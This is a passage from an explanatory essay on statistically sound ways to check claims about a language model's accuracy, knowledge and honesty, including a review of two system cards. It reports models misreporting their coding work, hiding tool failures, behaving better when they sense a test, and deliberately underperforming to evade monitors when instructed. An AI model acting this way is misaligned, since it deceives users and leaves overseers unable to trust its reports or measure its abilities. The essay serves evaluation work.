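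Ding's correlations between agreement and correctness ran from 0.20 to 0.59. Using agreement would save about 4% of the labels at the lowest correlation and 35% at the highest, so an evaluator who needed 400 labels would need 384 or 261. These savings are approximate because Ding measured rank correlations and the formula uses linear ones. In the invented example, the correlation is 0.46, which saves 21%.

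### Six ways to spend 400 checks

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the variance of the unweighted correction when the score is a yes or no from a model acting as judge. When there are many unlabelled answers, the numerator of this variance is the share of answers the judge gets wrong minus the square of its overall bias.

We can treat high agreement as a judge of this kind, with 8,000 answers labeled right and 2,000 labeled wrong. These labels are incorrect for 800 answers in the first group and 900 in the second, or 17% of the total. The numerator is therefore 0.170, compared with 0.154 for checked answers alone, so the unweighted correction makes the estimate slightly worse. The table compares this correction with other ways of using the same 400 checks.

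| How the evaluator uses agreement | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 3.8 |
| Correction at full weight | 4.0 |
| Correction at the best weight, 0.45 | 3.4 |
| 320 and 80 checks, in proportion to group size | 3.4 |
| 283 and 117 checks, the best possible division | 3.3 |
| 40 and 360 checks, because agreed answers seem safe | 7.5 |

Grouping and the best-weighted correction give the same margin because, with only two levels of agreement, they use the same information. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found a similar overlap in real data. They hid human judgements that other researchers had released, then revealed only those that each method selected. The data covered human preferences between responses, and 19 question-answering systems whose answers had to be supported by the evidence they cited. After they divided the items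 into ten groups by automatic score, adding the best fixed linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only another 1 to 5%.

The bottom row of the table also matches a real case. Liu and colleagues report that dividing checks unequally produced larger gains on some datasets but increased the error when confident scores led to fewer checks in groups whose true results varied. An evaluator can try to avoid this by using some of the checks as a pilot and dividing the rest based on the results. A cautious version of this method gave better estimates for 17 of the 19 systems than a division based on scores alone. But the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94% of the time, and the method helped in only one of eight preference comparisons.

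The choice of comparison can make a complicated method look better than it is. One active sampling method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems, but beat simple proportional sampling within score groups for only four. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with proportional sampling. Their scores came from automatic judges rather than from agreement, so the exact savings may differ, but the advice seems sound because proportional sampling needs no tuning.

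A good judge can save more human labels. In a case study in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), a model's verdicts were off by about 13 points on average. Methods that combined the verdicts with human labels corrected this error and gave intervals 16 to 20% narrower than those from the labels alone, so they could reach the same width with about 29 to 36% fewer labels. The verdicts alone gave the narrowest interval, but it wasn't valid.

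### Why the checked answers must be a random sample

The margins above assume that the evaluator drew the checked answers at random from the answers the claim covers. Angelopoulos and colleagues' basic method makes the same assumption when it treats checked and unchecked answers as coming from one distribution. If they don't, the bias no longer cancels, and the estimate is off on average by

$$\text{mean}_{\text{unchecked}}(f-Y) - \text{mean}_{\text{checked}}(f-Y).$$

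Suppose half of the 8,000 high-agreement answers concern facts in an encyclopedia, and the model gets 97% of those right. The other half concern facts in specialist documents, and it gets 83% of those right. Overall, 90% of the high-agreement answers are still right. But if the evaluator checks only the encyclopedia facts, because they are quick to look up, she will estimate the model's overall accuracy at 86.6%, give or take 2.6 points. The true figure of 81% is well outside that range. Checking more encyclopedia facts would narrow the range without correcting the error.

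Not every answer needs the same chance of selection. *Metric Match* (2026) describes work that chooses which items people should label instead of drawing them at random. The evaluator can still estimate accuracy from an uneven selection if she knows each answer's chance of being selected and weights it accordingly. With 40 checks in one group and 360 in the other, about 198 of the 400 checked answers would be right. The raw average of 49.5% is far too low, but weighting the two groups by size brings the estimate back to 81%. If she just picks answers that look suspicious, she doesn't know the selection chances she would need to weight them.

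The evaluator should also draw the sample after the model has answered. That way, the model can't lie only in the answers nobody will check, unless it can guess which questions are hard to check.

That exception matters for the untested drug, which no random sample of checked answers can include because nobody knows the answer yet. The closest substitute was a set of 50 similar drugs with recent trial results, and the model was right about 35 of them. Suppose its answers were stable for 40 of these drugs, and 31 of those 40 answers were right. If its answer about the untested drug is also stable, the best estimate of the chance that this answer is right is 78%, with a 95% interval from about 62 to 88%.

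This interval accounts only for random sampling error. Drugs that have completed trials may differ from those that haven't, for instance because companies test their most promising candidates first. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some forms of mismatch between checked and unchecked cases, but any correction requires an assumption about how the two differ.

### What each claim needs

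A claim about a model also needs to state clearly what evidence would overturn it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a way to document the reasoning behind decisions to deploy AI systems. They ask developers to show that the argument is coherent and, separately, that it is based on evidence and fact, which they call tethering. The safety-case methods they build on also look for defeaters, findings that would undermine the argument. They tried their proposal on only two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, so its value in real decisions is still unknown. But we can apply the same elements to claims about accuracy, knowledge and honesty.

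| Claim | Direct check | Consistency check | Finding that would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is accurate on these questions" | Check a random sample of its answers to those questions | Group the answers by agreement before sampling, and count contradictions to find a minimum number of errors | A new random sample gives a much lower accuracy, or the original sample left out some of the questions |
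| "It knows this" | Compare the answer with an established result | Reword the question, ask related ones, and set tasks that depend on the answer | The answer is false, changes with the wording, or conflicts with how the model answers related questions |
| "It says what it believes under these conditions" | Compare its reports with records of what it saw and did | Compare what it says under pressure with what it says and does without it | It acts on a different belief, behaves better when it recognises a test, or a copy trained to lie passes the same checks |

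Accuracy is an average, so it may not describe any particular answer well. In the worked example, the model is 81% accurate, but someone deciding whether to rely on one answer should use 90% if the model's repeated answers agree and 45% if they don't.

"It knows this" is a much stronger claim, because it requires one particular answer to be both true and stable. The evaluator can't support this claim where no established result exists. She can claim only that the model's stable answers to similar questions are usually right, as with the 78% for the untested drug. A doctor or an investor can still use that weaker claim to make a decision.

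Records make the best direct check for an honesty claim because they can show that the model had the relevant information. If a programming assistant reports that all the tests passed, but the log shows that it ran them and saw three failures, the false report probably wasn't due to ignorance. The claim still covers only the conditions tested. Even if a model tells no lies in 300 independent test conversations, its true rate of lying could be as high as 1% under those conditions and higher under others.

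### What two recent system cards support

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models with system cards describing their tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several direct checks on accuracy and honesty, most of which compare Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) emphasises an automated audit of the model's behaviour.

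| Test | Reported result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Astra: conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | Substantially fewer errors than Sol | More accurate than Sol on these conversations |
| Astra: HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians | 64.7, against 60.5 for Sol | Better answers than Sol on this benchmark |
| Astra: final reports on coding tasks | Sol misrepresents its work about four times as often | Reports its work more truthfully than Sol in these tests |
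| Astra: tasks that need search, with the search tool unavailable | Sol fails to admit the problem about ten times as often | More open than Sol about this limitation |
| Opus 5.5: thousands of simulated scenarios | Best audit scores of any model to date | Behaves better overall than earlier models in these scenarios |

The flagged conversations are not a random sample of what people ask, and OpenAI warns readers not to treat the error rates as typical. The comparison between models may also be biased, because OpenAI took the conversations from users of its earlier models. For example, an old and a new model could be equally accurate, each wrong on 10% of all questions, with unrelated errors. If the old model repeats its errors 80% of the time, it would be wrong on about 80% of the conversations flagged for its errors, while the new model would be wrong on about 10%. If Sol or its close relatives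 produced many of the flagged answers, this bias could explain some of Astra's advantage. Adding a random sample of unflagged conversations would show how much of the advantage comes from the bias.

That test measures whether the model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Both are direct checks. They support a limited claim about accuracy, but not the claim that "it knows this", because a single correct answer may be a guess. The table shows Astra's corrected HealthBench score, which OpenAI published on 22 September after finding a misconfiguration.

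The coding and search tests are better evidence about honesty than a test of factual accuracy would be, because they check how the model reports its own work. The coding test counts false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification and continuing background work. Some of these could be mistakes rather than lies, and failing to mention a broken search tool is an omission, which the usual definition of a lie doesn't cover. Both would still mislead a user. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage it. The results can therefore be used to compare Astra with Sol under test conditions, but not to estimate how often Astra misleads its users.

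The same card reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection. The absence of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of honesty, and a low score on a knowledge test doesn't prove that Astra lacks the knowledge. OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade the monitors. They don't show that Astra hides such behaviour on its own.

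Anthropic's audit result for Opus 5.5 supports a broader claim that is harder to interpret, because a model could get the best overall score by taking fewer destructive actions while lying as often as before. To support the honesty claim in the table, an evaluator would need separate results for honesty, such as the MASK scores Anthropic has reported for earlier Claude models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, Anthropic also judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low, but this is a different claim, since a model can give many dishonest answers without causing a catastrophe.

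Other Anthropic cards come closer to separating the properties. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested factual mistakes separately from mistakes about the model's input, and also tested resistance to false premises and to pressure to give in. It defined truthfulness as asserting only what the model believes, which matches the third claim in the table. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated less than Sonnet 4.6 but mentioned being in an evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. The second finding is a bigger problem for honesty claims than for accuracy claims, because a model that recognises a test may have a reason to behave well but still won't know facts it never learned.

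Outside evaluators can help check claims that currently rest on a developer's word. Anthropic says that METR and Frontier Design tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The value of such testing depends partly on what the evaluators can see. In one experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a dishonest developer answered some of an auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting this. The experiment used small classifiers, so its result is only suggestive for language models.

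OpenAI already has much of what it would need to make a stronger claim about Astra's honesty in coding work. It simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. These tasks are much closer to real use than scenarios written to provoke lies, though they come only from OpenAI's own staff. Reviewers could randomly select a few hundred of the simulated runs, some flagged and some not, and compare Astra's final reports with the logs. Weighting the results by the total number of flagged and unflagged runs would give an estimate, with a margin of error, of how often Astra misreports its work on tasks like these.
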